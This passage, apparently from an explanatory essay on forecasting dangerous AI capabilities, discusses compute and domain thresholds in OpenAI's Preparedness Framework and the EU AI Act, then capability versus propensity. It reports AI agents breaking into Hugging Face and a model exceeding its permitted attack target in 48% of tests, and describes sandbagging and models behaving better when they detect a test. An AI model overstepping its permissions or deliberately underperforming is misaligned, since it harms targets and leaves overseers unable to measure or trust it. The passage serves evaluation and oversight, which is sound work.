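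The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI's ability to improve itself. The highest level in cybersecurity, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra meets this threshold. That assessment doesn't require deciding whether Astra is generally intelligent. As Aguilera Briones points out, researchers can study how systems behave and what risks they pose without calling them generally intelligent.

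The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It imposes extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results and number of users.

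Training compute meets two of the requirements for a forecast very well, because developers know the figure, can estimate it before training starts, and have years of data on its growth. Its link to dangerous capabilities is weaker. A specialized biology model trained with far less compute could be more dangerous in its field than a chatbot above the compute threshold, and better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Training compute also excludes the compute used when the model runs, which can greatly improve performance.

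Comparing a model with the most advanced ones can understate its danger, because the frontier moves every few months while the danger of an ability depends on the world's defenses. GLM 5.3 can attack Firefox no matter how far ahead the best models get. Domain thresholds work better because an ability that passes one stays above it until defenses improve.

Generality is still useful to a regulator because a list of domains covers only the threats that somebody has thought of, and a very general system is more likely to have abilities that nobody tested. A regulator can sensibly use generality and compute to choose which models to examine closely, then use domain tests to judge how dangerous each one is. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tying decisions to concrete signs, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help.

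### What a system can do and what it will do

A capability score measures what a system can do when it tries. How often the system will do harm of its own accord also depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. A more capable system will therefore not necessarily do harm more often.

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A forecast that assumed more capable models misbehave more often would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

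A model that shows no harmful behavior in a test may still show it in use. Zero instances in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and a model might behave better if it detected a test. Propensity also matters less when the danger comes from someone misusing the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, and its abilities are then a better guide to the danger.

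A system's propensities can distort its capability scores. It may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt language models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. Those models were following instructions, but a model might sandbag without being told to if training had given it an aim that a high score would threaten, such as avoiding restrictions.

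Sandbagging is especially bad for forecasts because it may grow along with ability. Suppose three generations of a model can solve 20%, 40% and 80% of a set of attack tasks. The first always tries, the second deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could solve, and the third fails three quarters of them. Testers then measure 20%, 30% and 20%, which shows no overall increase even though the dangerous ability has quadrupled.

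A general capability score can help testers even if it is too rough to predict when a model will be able to carry out an attack. If a model's other results suggest that it should solve about 70% of the cyber tasks and it solves 30%, testers have a reason to investigate. The model might have a real weakness, be refusing, or be holding back. Testers can try to find out by training it to succeed at similar tasks, because a large, sudden improvement would suggest that it already had the ability. A model that held back equally on every task would show no mismatch between its results. Testers would still have some reason for suspicion if its scores were low for the amount of compute used to train it, because the model can't change that amount by failing tests.
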